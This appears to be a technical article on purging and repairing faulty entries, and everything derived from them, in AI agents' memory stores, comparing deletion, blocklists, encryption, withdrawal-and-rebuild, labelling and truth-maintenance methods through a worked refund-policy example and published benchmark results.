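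When Mukkuzhi and colleagues rebuilt the index from the surviving records, the shift was still exactly 0.1522. The shift more likely measures the deleted record's absence than its lingering influence, because an index built only from the surviving records is, apart from random choices during construction, the same as one that never contained the deleted record. Mukkuzhi and colleagues instead conclude that the influence survives even a rebuild. They also report that their own repair method cuts the shift to 0.0012. By their definition that would be a failure, because an index that had never held the record should differ from the earlier results by about 0.15.

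With only 500 records, they could have built a second index without the target and compared the two directly. An operator worried about hidden vectors can do the same and, if the store is small, keep the rebuilt index.

### Copies in databases and history files

Ameur and colleagues deleted their 35 planted secrets and then examined the remaining files. All 35 messages were still in free pages, the parts of a database file that the software has released but not yet overwritten. They also reversed the soft deletion in the HNSW index, and for 26 of the secrets, the restored vector was enough to pick the true sentence out of 100 candidates.

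For errors, soft-deleted entries are a bigger risk than data left in free pages. No agent reads free pages in normal operation, because that takes a deliberate search through the raw file. But a single function call can reverse a soft deletion and make N1 searchable again, and a buggy maintenance script could make that call by accident.

Mem0 keeps copies of deleted memories. Ameur and colleagues gave version 2.2.1 six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, and then deleted every memory that a search for the two topics found. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in Mem0's files. Its delete function writes the memory's old text to a history file, and the vector database's file had also kept the text. In a run with 60 messages, six secrets remained in the history file.

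The history file is useful for auditing errors, but it also stores raw messages, including the last ten that Mem0 gives the model. If one of them is the faulty agent's reply about a 90-day window, the model can write N1 again right after the operator deletes it. This risk ends once ten newer messages have arrived, but an operator who purges memory mid-conversation should clear the recent messages too.

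Hosted services add settings that determine whether embeddings remain after a deletion. Amazon Bedrock's knowledge bases split a company's documents into passages, embed them and make them searchable for agents. According to AWS's *Delete an Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, the default "Delete" policy removes the embedded data when someone deletes the data source or the knowledge base, while the "Retain" policy keeps it. Neither policy deletes the vector store itself, so the customer has to delete it separately. If the shop had imported a faulty policy manual under "Retain", removing the manual as a data source would leave its passages in the store, where any other application that searches it could presumably still find them.

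Clean-up can fail even under the "Delete" policy. AWS's *Delete a data source from your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base* lists configuration and access problems as causes, and the data source then shows the status DELETE_UNSUCCESSFUL. A user in the forum post *failed to delete data source from knowledge base* quotes the resulting error message, which suggests switching the policy to "Retain" if the problem persists. That may clear the error, but it leaves the embeddings in place.

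### Blocklists and restored backups

A *blocklist* is a list of deleted entries that the software checks before it passes search results to the agent. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for medical agents that uses one. The software adds an entry's identifier to the list as soon as someone asks for its deletion. For each search, it fetches two to three times as many candidates as it needs, so that enough remain after it drops the blocked ones.

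The system rebuilds the vector index once the list contains more than 100 entries. *Agentic Unlearning* gives the computation for a rebuild as O(N·d), so it grows in proportion to the number of active memories N and the length d of each embedding. The average over τ deletions is O(N·d/τ) per deletion. With 10,000 memories, embeddings of 1,536 numbers and τ = 100, a rebuild processes about 15 million numbers, or roughly 150,000 per deletion. Building an HNSW graph takes somewhat more computation because every insertion also requires a search, but the total is modest for a store of this size. An operator can therefore rebuild the index right after purging a faulty agent's notes, without waiting for the list to pass 100 entries.

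A blocklist protects only the searches that check it, so a reporting tool that queries the database directly can still return N1. It also matches only by identifier, so a written-back note such as N5 gets through.

The main advantage of a blocklist over a deletion mark is that an operator can store it separately. The backup from the night before the purge contains N1, S, R and N4 as ordinary, searchable entries, and no later rebuild changes it. If a disk fails a week after the purge and the shop restores that backup, the error becomes searchable again. With a separate blocklist, the operator can remove the four entries again before the agent goes back to work.

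Routine synchronisation can have the same effect as a restore. Google Cloud Search, a search service for company documents, keeps a soft-deleted item for seven to ten days. The service restores the item if a connected system resubmits it with a higher version number during that time, according to Google's *Handle revisions after manual deletes*. An agent's memory could have the same problem if the operator deleted N1 only from the index and a nightly job then copied it back from another database.

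### Encryption that follows lineage

Encryption can make old copies useless wherever they are. Ameur and colleagues encrypt every entry and derive its key from the keys of the entries it was made from. In simplified form, the key of an object o with parents p₁ to pₘ is

k_o = H(k_p₁, …, k_pₘ, F(t_o)),

where H is a one-way function, t_o is the object's random tag, and F turns the tag into a secret value. The store can permanently lose its ability to compute F for one chosen tag while keeping it for all others.

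In the refund case, S's key depends on the keys of N1, N2 and N3, and the keys of R and N4 depend on S's key. If the operator discards the secret value for N1, all four entries become unreadable at once. The software does not have to find their copies, even in free pages and backups, provided that no backup contains the old secret state. The embeddings are stored in small encrypted groups, and each group's key depends on the keys of all its members. The software rebuilds a group without the forgotten entries and can no longer decrypt the old version. With a million stored objects, a forget request took about nine milliseconds.

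An attacker with all the files and the current keys recovered none of the 35 secrets under Ameur and colleagues' sound rule for recording parents. Giving each entry an independent key cleared the free pages but left the model's own copies readable. The sound rule is stricter, but it makes valid memories unreadable along with the faulty ones.

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a simpler scheme that encrypts only the deleted vectors and destroys the key. This prevents anyone from reconstructing the text, but the encrypted vectors stay in the graph, and in their test recall over the top ten results fell from 100% to 90.4%. An operator removing an error would do better with plain soft deletion and a rebuild, since an encrypted vector left in the graph is no safer for the agent than a soft-deleted one.

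Destroying keys is also irreversible, and a note can be wrongly diagnosed as faulty. If the operator later learns that the 90-day window was a genuine holiday offer, they can easily restore a quarantined copy of S, but they can't recover an encrypted copy without its key.

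## The case for withdrawing everything derived from a faulty entry

Like encryption, withdrawal takes a faulty note and all its descendants out of use, but it keeps the copies so that the operator can restore them. As soon as the shop's operator reports N1, the software removes N1, S, R and N4 from the searchable store. Each entry returns only after it has passed a check or been rewritten. The repair can take as long as necessary, because the agent can't retrieve the error in the meantime.

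The main argument for working in this order is that when the operator discovers the fault, they know little more than that N1 is wrong. They don't yet know that R depends on the 90-day window or that N4 contains a wrong date, and to find out they have to read each entry and work out how the agent arrived at it. The lineage graph immediately shows which entries might be affected.

Withholding a sound summary also does less harm than leaving a wrong one in place. If a sound summary is unavailable for an hour, the agent has to look up a customer's contact preference again. With a wrong summary, it may promise refunds that the shop doesn't owe and save those promises as new notes.

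In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when someone corrects a source but not the conclusions drawn from it. They simulated a supply-chain assistant that received 24 invented facts per episode, six of them wrong. The assistant answered yes-or-no questions about the facts and stored its answers. Twenty steps after a wrong fact arrived, the software replaced it with the right one.

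The researchers then looked at 462 later questions for which an outdated conclusion was still in memory. The assistant answered 90.7% of them correctly, and 99.6% after the researchers removed the conclusion. Replacing it with an unrelated conclusion of the same length gave 99.1%, so the outdated content lowered accuracy, not the extra text.

The damage grew with the number of layers. When the researchers lengthened the chain of derived conclusions from one step to five and repaired nothing, final errors rose from 0.02 to 0.94 per episode with one model and from 0 to 0.86 with another. The damage also grew the longer an error went uncorrected, because more conclusions came to depend on it. The original mistakes were in source facts, not in an agent's own notes, but an outdated conclusion should mislead an agent the same way in either case.

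### Precedents in databases

Database designers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A *materialized view* is a stored query result, such as each customer's total spending. When an order changes, the stored total becomes wrong. *Deriving Production Rules for Incremental View Maintenance* (Ceri and Widom, 1991) describes a system that generates update rules from a view's definition. When an underlying table changes, the rules usually compute only the difference and apply it to the view, but they recompute the whole view where that isn't possible.

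Some views are harder to maintain because their entries depend on one another. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) introduced an algorithm for such views, Delete and Rederive, which first deletes more entries than necessary and then restores those that still hold. Suppose a view lists the towns a delivery van can reach from the depot, and the road to Ashby closes. The algorithm deletes Ashby and every town the van could have reached through it, then restores each town the van can still reach another way.

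The second step takes extra computation. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (2017) covers databases that store every conclusion of a set of logical rules, and uses Delete and Rederive as its main example. It identifies running rules backwards, from a conclusion to the facts that might support it, as a significant source of inefficiency.

Withdrawing entries first and repairing them afterwards applies the same idea to an agent's memory. A database query gives the same result every time, so a recomputed entry is correct by definition. But a language model may write a different summary on each attempt, and some will be wrong, so a rewritten entry needs to be checked before it returns to use.

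### How MemoRepair works

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete version of this approach for agents. Its method, MemoRepair, starts from a graph with two kinds of edges. Influence edges correspond to the arrows in the shop's lineage graph, while semantic edges connect texts with related content and help only with search. MemoRepair follows only the influence edges, so the shop's genuine refund policy stays in use even though its wording closely resembles N1.

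A repair begins with a set F of invalid objects and the type of event. The event can be a deletion, a correction, or a migration, where a tool has changed how other software must call it. A faulty note usually calls for a correction, because the operator can supply the right fact. In the refund case, F contains only N1, and a new note giving the window as 30 days replaces it.

The software next finds the affected set C(F), the closure of F along influence edges, which here is {N1, S, R, N4}. It withdraws the whole set before any repair starts, a step Zhao and colleagues call the withdrawal barrier. When they left the barrier out, repairs took about half as long, but the agent could use every affected object until the repairs finished.

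The software then assigns each descendant one of four treatments:

- **Remove** it, if too little valid material remains to rebuild it. If the agent had saved the answer "90 days" as N5 and the operator deleted N1 without a replacement, N5 would have nothing left to say.
- **Recompute** it, if running the same fixed procedure again gives a definite result. Embeddings fit this description.
- **Regenerate** it, if a language model can write it again from valid sources. This applies to S, R and N4.
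- **Retrain** it, if it is a skill stored in a model's weights, where deleting text has no effect.

Regeneration uses only valid material. The new S draws on N2, N3 and the replacement for N1. The new N4 draws on the new S and the policy tool's result, and should give 31 March as the last day for a refund.

MemoRepair rebuilds the summary S before N4 and R, because a summary has to be right before anything else can use it. If the new S fails its check, all three stay withdrawn. If two objects depend on each other, MemoRepair rebuilds neither.

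The checks depend on the treatment. A recomputed object must match the result of replaying the procedure, and a regenerated text must have the right format and pass tests on known tasks. For S, one such test could be a question about the refund window, with 30 days as the correct answer.

Regenerated text needs both a format check and task tests. When Zhao and colleagues checked only the format, 88.6% of the objects that should have failed got through, which isn't surprising, since a summary with the wrong refund window can still be well formatted. With only the task tests, 29.8% got through, and with both, none did. That last result covers only the faults they tested, and they acknowledge that an object can pass every check and still be wrong in a later situation.

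### Choosing what to rebuild

Rebuilding takes model calls and tests, and some objects aren't worth the expense. MemoRepair gives each candidate i a value w_i and a repair cost c_i. A cost weight λ (lambda) sets how much value a unit of cost has to bring in. The variable x_i is 1 if the software rebuilds the object and 0 if the object stays withdrawn. The software then solves

maximise Σ w_i x_i − λ Σ c_i x_i

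subject to

x_i ≤ v_i for every candidate i, and
x_i ≤ x_j for every object j that i needs.

In the first condition, v_i is 1 if the repair is possible and 0 if it isn't, so the software never selects an impossible repair. Under the second condition, an object can return only if every affected object it depends on also returns.

The value and cost of an object combine into a net weight, w_i − λc_i. With λ = 0.3, the refund case might look like this:

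| Object | Value | Cost | Needs | Net weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 5 | nothing withdrawn | 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 |
| N4 | 3 | 2 | S | 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.4 |
| R | 1 | 5 | S | 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 |

S isn't worth rebuilding on its own, but N4 can't be restored without it, and together they have a net weight of 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9. Adding R would lower the total to 1.4, and rebuilding nothing would give 0. The software therefore rebuilds S and N4 and leaves R withdrawn.

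What gets restored depends on λ. If λ is below 0.2, restoring R gains more than it loses, so R is restored too. If λ is above 4/7 (about 0.57), restoring even S and N4 together loses more than it gains, so everything stays withdrawn.

The best choice also depends on how the operator sets up the repair. If the software wrote N4 directly from the corrected refund note and the policy tool's result, N4 would no longer need S, and the best choice would be N4 alone, with a net weight of 2.4. Zhao and colleagues keep these repair-time needs in a separate graph because the sources used to rebuild an object can differ from its original ones.

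With three objects, it's easy to compare every permitted selection, but with 50 there could be more than 10¹⁵. MemoRepair avoids comparing them all by treating the choice as a *minimum cut*, the standard problem of separating two points in a network of pipes by removing pipes with the least total capacity.

The network has a source, a sink, and a node for each object. A pipe runs from the source to each object with a positive net weight, and its capacity equals that weight. A pipe runs from each object with a negative net weight to the sink, and its capacity equals the weight's absolute value. A pipe of practically unlimited capacity runs from each object to every object it depends on.

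A cut divides the nodes into two groups, one containing the source and the other containing the sink. Its capacity is the total capacity of the pipes that lead from the source's group to the sink's group. The objects in the source's group are the ones to rebuild. If N4 is in that group and S is not, the cut crosses the unlimited pipe from N4 to S, which makes its capacity far too large to be the smallest. The cut with the smallest capacity therefore always satisfies the rule about needed objects.

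The remaining cost counts what the selection gives up. Leaving N4 withdrawn cuts the pipe from the source and loses 2.4. Rebuilding S cuts its pipe to the sink and costs 0.5, and the same goes for R. The possible cuts in the refund case are

- nothing rebuilt: 2.4
- S alone: 2.4 + 0.5 = 2.9
- S and R: 2.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.4
- S and N4: 0.5
- S, N4 and R: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

The value of each cut is the sum of all positive weights, here 2.4, minus the net weight of the selection. The smallest cut therefore gives the best selection. Its value is 0.5, so the selection's net weight is 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9, as before. Standard algorithms find minimum cuts quickly even in large networks. A fixed repair budget, such as 100 model calls, would make the choice a form of the much harder knapsack problem, so Zhao and colleagues use a cost weight instead.

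In practice, this selection step may matter less than the withdrawal. Chae and colleagues reimplemented MemoRepair's selection rule for their own test and gave every conclusion the same value of 1. With λ = 0.3, the rule then selects a conclusion for repair unless rebuilding it takes more than 3.3 times the average number of tokens. It selected all 2,659 candidates.

### Tests on ToolBench and MemoryArena

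Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on two existing collections. ToolBench contains records of agents calling software tools, along with cached results and stored procedures. MemoryArena contains long histories with user preferences and past events. The researchers deleted or corrected items in these records, or simulated a change to a tool, and then tracked the effects. None of these changes is a fault in the agent, though correcting an item is similar to what the shop's operator has to do.

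Six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM, were first tested on the same records. The share of affected objects that remained usable ranged from 69.8% for Zep, after deletions on ToolBench, to 94.3% for O-Mem, after tool changes on MemoryArena. After corrections, Mem0 left 80.2% usable on ToolBench and 82.4% on MemoryArena. In every test, more than 90% of the agents' later actions used invalid information.

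After MemoRepair's withdrawal, no affected objects were usable. MemoRepair withdraws exactly the objects that the graph marks as affected, and the measure counts how many of those the agent can still use, so the result follows by definition. Zhao and colleagues describe the zero as a guarantee under complete lineage. If the graph lacks an arrow, the objects it would have led to stay in use.

None of the six systems has a function for withdrawing content derived from a faulty entry. The comparison therefore shows how much of that content remains when an operator relies on the systems' normal updates, rather than which withdrawal method works best.

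The share of objects restored is an empirical result, because it depends on whether repairs were possible and passed their checks. The table gives it as a percentage of the objects that the software didn't mark for removal. The last column compares MemoRepair's cost with the cost of attempting every possible repair.

| Collection and event | Returned when repairing everything possible | Returned by MemoRepair | Relative cost of MemoRepair |
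|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, tool change | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, tool change | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.64 |

The selection rule keeps more than 90% of the achievable repairs for 57–76% of the cost. A simpler rule that picks objects by their ratio of value to cost returned fewer objects in every case and cost more.

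But few withdrawn items can be restored. After a deletion on MemoryArena, about 95% of the candidates stayed withdrawn whatever the rule, mostly because they couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted item. Anything that needs an item that can't be rebuilt must stay withdrawn too.

Corrections did much better, which is encouraging for faulty notes. If an operator replaces N1 with the right refund window, the software has something to rebuild S from, whereas only deleting N1 may lose more of what came after it. But even after corrections, fewer than half of the candidates returned on ToolBench, and about a third on MemoryArena.

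### Whether withdrawal disables the agent

If most withdrawn objects never return, the purge might leave an agent worse off. Zhao and colleagues address this with a task score. The figures below are percentage points lost, averaged over all tasks.

| Policy | ToolBench, deletion | ToolBench, correction | MemoryArena, deletion | MemoryArena, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything in use | −2.78 | −2.78 | −4.44 | −4.44 |
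| Withdraw everything, rebuild nothing | −1.96 | −1.96 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| MemoRepair | −1.60 | −1.11 | −3.79 | −2.98 |

Withdrawal alone appears to be better than doing nothing, and rebuilding adds a further gain. However, the researchers calculated this score from the state of the memory and didn't measure how many tasks the agent completed. For a task that uses a set A of affected objects, the score is

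s = 1 − (|U| + ½|L|) / |A|,

where U contains the objects without a checked replacement and L contains those whose old version is still visible. Suppose a task uses four affected objects. Leaving all four in place gives 1 − (4 + 2)/4 = −0.5, while withdrawing all four gives 1 − 4/4 = 0. Withdrawal wins because the formula penalises inaction twice.

The reported losses don't quite fit the formula either. If a task uses the same objects under both policies, the loss from inaction should be exactly 1.5 times the loss from withdrawal, but the ratio in the table is 1.42 on ToolBench and 1.11 on MemoryArena. The scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent can manage without the withdrawn objects.

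Chae and colleagues counted actual wrong answers, and their results are less favourable to withdrawal by itself. In the supply-chain test, they compared three policies after correcting the sources:

| Policy | Errors per episode, GPT-5.6 Luna | Errors per episode, DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Leave derived conclusions in use | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Withdraw them, rebuild nothing | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Withdraw them and rebuild them | 0.02 | 0.00 |

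Withdrawal without rebuilding gave more errors than no repair. The confidence intervals overlap, so withdrawal alone might not be worse than no repair, but it certainly wasn't the large improvement you would expect from the task score. Rebuilding removed nearly every error.

A second test, which used chains of ordinary facts from a public benchmark, gave the opposite result. To answer a question, the assistant had to follow several facts in turn, and it stored the intermediate answer. In 38 cases, a later update made that stored answer wrong. When the assistant kept it, accuracy was 55.3% with Luna and 76.3% with DeepSeek. Withdrawing it without a replacement raised accuracy to 92.1% and 97.4%, the same as if the assistant had never stored it.

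The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the agent can still reach the sources. In the second test, the facts were still in memory, so the assistant could work out the answer again. In the first, many questions built on earlier conclusions, and withdrawing those conclusions probably left the assistant without the inputs it needed. In that test, the assistant was also instructed to make its best judgement when a fact was missing.

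The shop's agent can do without S, because N2, N3 and the policy tool are still available. It can do without N4 if it is allowed to query the tool again. If the operator tells the agent to look up a missing refund window rather than guess it, withdrawal should do much less harm. If the shop had deleted the source records to save space, withdrawing S would be a loss, and the rebuild would be more urgent but less likely to succeed.

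### Warning labels and version stamps

A milder approach leaves suspect entries in the store and labels them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give every memory one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. When new evidence replaces a memory, the software marks the old memory as superseded and traces what depends on it. A claim that the old memory supported is marked as needing verification, and a decision that used the claim becomes historical only. In their example, news that a hotel has sold out changes the status of an earlier note about its rooms, then of a claim based on the note, and then of a booking plan.

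The labels change the search ranking. For a question about the present, an active memory gets a bonus of 0.12 and a superseded one a penalty of 0.22. For a question about the past, the ranking favours superseded memories instead. The agent also sees the labels in its prompt. Labelling old entries keeps them available for audits, whereas overwriting them does lasting damage. In the same test, a system that rewrote memories in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 100% for the labelled memory.

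The evidence that labelling descendants improves answers is weaker. With the full method, the agent got 3 of 300 questions wrong. When labels didn't spread to descendants, it got 11 wrong, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Each test case had only six old memories and the prompt had room for five entries, so the agent nearly always saw the new evidence anyway. The researchers also supplied the arrows linking entries to their descendants. Labels might help more in a large store, but unlike withdrawal, they work only if the agent heeds them.

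Version stamps keep the strict rule but avoid a search through the graph. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (Wu and Canedo, 2026) studied agents that remember how to fix rejected requests. For example, a payment service rejects an order that lacks the right promotional code and supplies the code in its reply. The agent stores the fix and reuses it, which works until the service changes its codes.

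Under an invalidation contract, the service's reply also names the table that the fix came from and gives the current version of every table. The agent stores the name and version with the fix. If a later reply shows a different version of that table, the agent drops the fix without first trying it and failing. If a fix depends on several tables, the agent stores a list of their versions and drops the fix when any of them changes.

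Wu and Canedo tested this with seven models over 9,432 episodes, using two services they had built. The version check worked every time and made the replies about 15% larger. But a stamp on a whole table was too coarse, so in the payment test the agents typically dropped four fixes when only one had become wrong.

One of the sound fixes they lost specified which payment token to use. On four of the seven models, first-attempt success on tasks that needed this fix fell from 67% to zero. When the service also identified the changed row, the agents dropped only the wrong fix, and success returned to 67%. Each percentage is based on only nine tasks, but the direction was the same on all four models.

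These stamps track changes in a service's data, so they wouldn't have caught N1. The shop's refund policy hadn't changed, but the agent wrote it down wrongly. To trace a faulty agent's errors, the software would have to stamp each entry with the version of the agent that wrote it, and each new entry would have to inherit the stamps of everything in its writer's prompt. N4 would then carry the faulty version's stamp, because the sound agent that wrote it had read S.

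The operator could then block that version, and every later search would skip N1, S, R and N4. Those searches would also skip N2 and N3, which are correct, and the wrong delivery fee, which nobody has noticed yet.

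## The case for keeping what still has independent support

The argument against blocking entries this broadly is that a conclusion derived from a faulty entry can still be true. The faulty agent copied N3 correctly from the policy tool, and the approval rule is still true even though it appears in S next to a wrong refund window.

*Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) measures how often descendants are still sound. It checks six amendments to policy clauses against 80 stored outputs written under those policies. Complete lineage flagged 56 combinations of amendment and output. The output needed new content in 40 of them and was still acceptable in the other 16 (29%). Flagging everything from the amended document caught the same 40, along with 80 sound ones.

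Removing too much also creates work. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested agents that publish software after checking that each package passes verification. The agents stored each result to avoid repeating the check. When something like a signing key failed, discarding every stored result was as safe as discarding only those that depended on the failed item, but the agents then ran 32% more checks. In that test, a package failed if anything it depended on failed, so every descendant was invalid. The 32% therefore reflects the extra checks caused by ignoring lineage, but it doesn't show how many checks an operator could avoid by looking for descendants that have other support.

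### How truth maintenance retracts a belief

The idea of keeping a conclusion as long as one good reason for it remains goes back to Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) briefly describes that system. A truth maintenance system works alongside a reasoning program and records why the program holds each of its beliefs. A belief is *in* if the program currently holds it and *out* if it doesn't. A *justification* is a set of beliefs that together lead to a conclusion. In the simplest case, a conclusion is *in* as long as at least one of its justifications consists entirely of beliefs that are *in*.

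Take three beliefs:

- A: The courier's website lists the parcel as delivered.
- B: The customer says the parcel arrived.
- C: The parcel has arrived.

C has two justifications, {A} and {B}. Suppose the shop discovers that the website entry belongs to a different parcel. A goes out, but C stays in because of B. If the customer then writes that they had confused two orders, B goes out too, and C goes out with its last justification. This means only that the system has no remaining support for the claim that the parcel arrived, not that the parcel is lost. Cascading invalidation would have withdrawn C at the first step, while the customer's statement still supported it.

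A justification holds only if every belief in it holds. A refund deadline follows from the order date and the refund window together, so it is withdrawn if either of them is, however reliable the other is.

Doyle's system also rules out circular support by requiring support that doesn't lead back to the belief itself. In the shop, the written-back answer N5 might become a source for the next summary, which then supports further notes like N5. If the software only checked that each entry had a source, the summary and the notes could stay in memory by supporting each other after N1 was gone.

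De Kleer's own version stores the result of this tracing with every belief. Each belief has a label that lists the smallest sets of basic assumptions from which it follows. If C follows from either of the assumptions A and B, its label is {{A}, {B}}. Suppose W is the assumption that the refund period starts on delivery, and D is the conclusion that the refund period has started. D needs both C and W, so its label is {{A, W}, {B, W}}. To withdraw an assumption, the software ignores every set that contains it. D therefore keeps the support of {B, W} if A is withdrawn, but has no support if W is withdrawn. The software can read this from the label without searching the graph. But n assumptions allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 assumptions.

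In both systems, the reasoning program supplies the justifications, and the truth maintenance system treats each belief as a single unit. An agent's memory rarely meets these conditions. A note often contains several claims, and the log may list the note's sources without showing which claim depends on which source.

### Dependency-guided rollback repair

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, by Wang and colleagues, applies a similar idea to language-model agents. Its method, dependency-guided rollback repair, starts after an agent has given a wrong answer and someone has identified the faulty memories behind it. The method then produces a new answer and a repaired memory store.

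The agent's software records a graph of the agent's actions and memory. The nodes are user messages, memory records and individual steps, such as reading a memory, making a claim, planning, calling a tool or answering. Typed edges connect them. For example, a *support* edge runs from a memory to a step that relied on it, and a *produce* edge runs from a step to the memory it wrote. Other edges record the order of steps, but the tracing ignores them because a later step doesn't necessarily depend on an earlier error.

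Tracing normally begins at the step that wrote the faulty memory, or at the memory itself if the log has no such step. The software collects everything it can reach from there into a set A₀ of possibly affected items. In the refund case, A₀ contains N1, S, R and N4, plus any claims, plans and answers that relied on them.

The software then looks for independent support. Let F be the set of diagnosed faulty memories and Pred(v) the evidence that a step v cites. The test is

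v has support if some p in Pred(v) lies outside both F and A₀.

A user's message doesn't count as support for a step, since it usually prompts the step without confirming it. For a derived memory, the software traces the recorded sources backwards and accepts the memory if any path ends at a trusted origin, which can be a user's message, an unaffected tool result or an active memory with no recorded sources.

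The software deletes the diagnosed faults and keeps the supported items. It quarantines an unsupported derived memory if the text still contains a number, date, identifier or status term that appears in a faulty memory and in no clean one. Otherwise, the memory stays in use.

Finally, the agent reruns the unsupported steps, including tool calls, that could have influenced its last answer, and reuses the results of supported steps. This repeats far fewer steps than replaying everything since the fault. The method repairs only the agent's own records, so it can't take back a refund the shop has already paid.

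One test case closely resembles the refund example. A correct summary gave a 30-day refund window for an order, and an injected error changed it to 45 days in an updated version. Tracing found 21 affected items, including five memories. The software deleted the wrong summary and reran the step that had written it, which gave 30 days again. It kept four other memories that were derived from the wrong summary but also had support elsewhere.

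### What the support test does to N4

N4 passes the test because one of its sources, the policy tool's result, doesn't depend on N1. The software therefore keeps the whole note, including the wrong refund date. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call the test deliberately lenient. In their example, a travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget passes because of a source that confirms only the destination.

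The test is even more lenient with summaries. S has a path to a trusted origin because it descends from N2, which came from a customer's message. R comes from S, so it seems to pass too under the published wording of the rule, even though a customer's preference for email doesn't support offering late refunds.

The telltale-detail rule would miss most of these errors as well. If all three derived entries failed the support test, the software would quarantine S because it contains the number 90. R contains no number, and the date in N4 doesn't appear in N1, so R and N4 would stay in use.

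A stricter test would follow Doyle's rule that everything within a justification is necessary, and would apply it to each claim separately:

| Claim in N4 | Evidence it needs | One clean source is enough | All needed evidence must be clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order needs a manager's approval | Policy tool's result | Keep | Keep |
| A refund is possible until 30 May | Order date and refund window | Keep | Withdraw |

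The stricter test gives the right answer for both claims, but it needs a more detailed log. The software would have to divide each note into claims and record the evidence each claim requires. A language model could do this while writing the note, though it would make some mistakes.

### Results of rollback repair

Wang and colleagues built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support and injected four kinds of fault: corrupted values, outdated memories, memories about the wrong user, and errors in summaries. They kept only cases in which the fault changed the agent's final answer and affected at least one later step. Every method received the list of faulty memories, so the test covers repair but not diagnosis.

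The main alternative was a language model that read a condensed record of the failed run and wrote its own repair plan. After each successful repair, the researchers loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asked the last question again. *Recurrence* is the share of successful repairs that failed this second test. The fourth column below, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of all cases that the agent got right both times. All results in the table come from GPT-4o.

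| Method | Correct after repair | Recurrence | Correct both times | Sound memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all memories | 40.7% | 19.7% | 32.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete memories used in affected steps | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19.3% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Plan by a language model | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68.0% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Rollback repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 62.7% | 100% | 5.7 |
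| Rollback repair without the support test | 88.0% | 26.5% | 64.7% | 98.6% | 6.5 |
| Rollback repair with broad replay | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78.0% | 100% | 24.0 |

Rollback repair gave the right answer immediately in 12 more cases than the language model's plan, but it did worse once the agent reused the memory. Performance on reuse matters more to an operator cleaning up a store. Broad replay, which reruns nearly every step the software can rerun, cut recurrence to 7.1% but needed about four times as many model calls.

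Outdated memories accounted for 25 of the 34 recurrences, summary errors for six and corrupted values for none. A wrong note like N1 most resembles a corrupted value, so the overall rate of 26.6% probably overstates the risk for it. The measure also counts an answer as a recurrence if it merely lacks the right fact. In the outdated-memory cases, the faulty store also lacked the newer memory that should have replaced the old one, so some recurrences may be gaps in the agent's knowledge.

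The comparison also depends on the model. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, rollback repair and the language model's plan were nearly equal, at 66.7% and 66.0% correct both times. With Qwen3.6-27B, rollback repair led 62.0% to 49.3%. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

The results provide little evidence about the support test itself. Leaving it out gave the right answer in four more cases and lost 1.4% of the sound memories. The software examined 143 derived memories, counted 141 as supported and quarantined none. You'd expect a high pass rate from such a lenient rule, since most derived memories have at least one clean ancestor. The benchmark therefore barely tests the clean-up of derived memory, and mostly measures what happens when software deletes the named faults and reruns the steps that produced them.

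The benchmark doesn't show much loss from blanket removal either, if the agent rebuilds what it lost. In another variant, the software quarantined every derived memory it examined and reran all affected steps. It still kept 99.6% of the sound memories, probably because a rewritten version counts as kept. However, only 71.3% of the answers were correct, and recurrence rose to 43.0%. The variant also dropped other parts of the planning, so quarantine may not have caused the worse results.

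Wang and colleagues then adapted 50 cases from LongMemEval-V2, a benchmark of long agent histories. The cases involve procedures such as finding a button in a business application, and 45 of them contain two to four faulty memories. Rollback repair gave the right answer in 68.0% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the next best method, which replays the run from its most suspicious step, and 26.0% for the language model's plan. Recurrence after rollback repair was 5.9% (two of 34 cases). The software quarantined only one derived memory, so this test provides almost no evidence about cleaning up summaries.

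### When support counts as independent

Wang and colleagues' test accepts any active memory as evidence unless someone has diagnosed it as faulty. This is risky after an agent has run with a fault for two days. Suppose the faulty agent wrote another note, N6, saying that customers have three months to return goods, and nobody noticed. N6 doesn't descend from N1, so it would count as independent support for the 90-day window.

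In one of the adapted cases, three injected memories gave the same wrong label for a button. They were a record of the page, a statement drawn from it, and a short stored answer. The researchers told the software that all three were faulty. If they had named only the short answer, the page record would have passed as trusted evidence for the wrong label.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a stricter definition. Two entries count as independent only if the original sources behind them don't overlap:

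Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅, where neither set is empty.

Roots(u) contains only sources that the operator's policy accepts. Under this rule, five summaries of one web page count as one source, and treating them as five is *false corroboration*. If the operator doesn't accept the faulty agent's own notes as roots, N6 can't support anything, because it has no other source. N2 and N3 would still be usable, since they trace back to a customer's message and a tool result.

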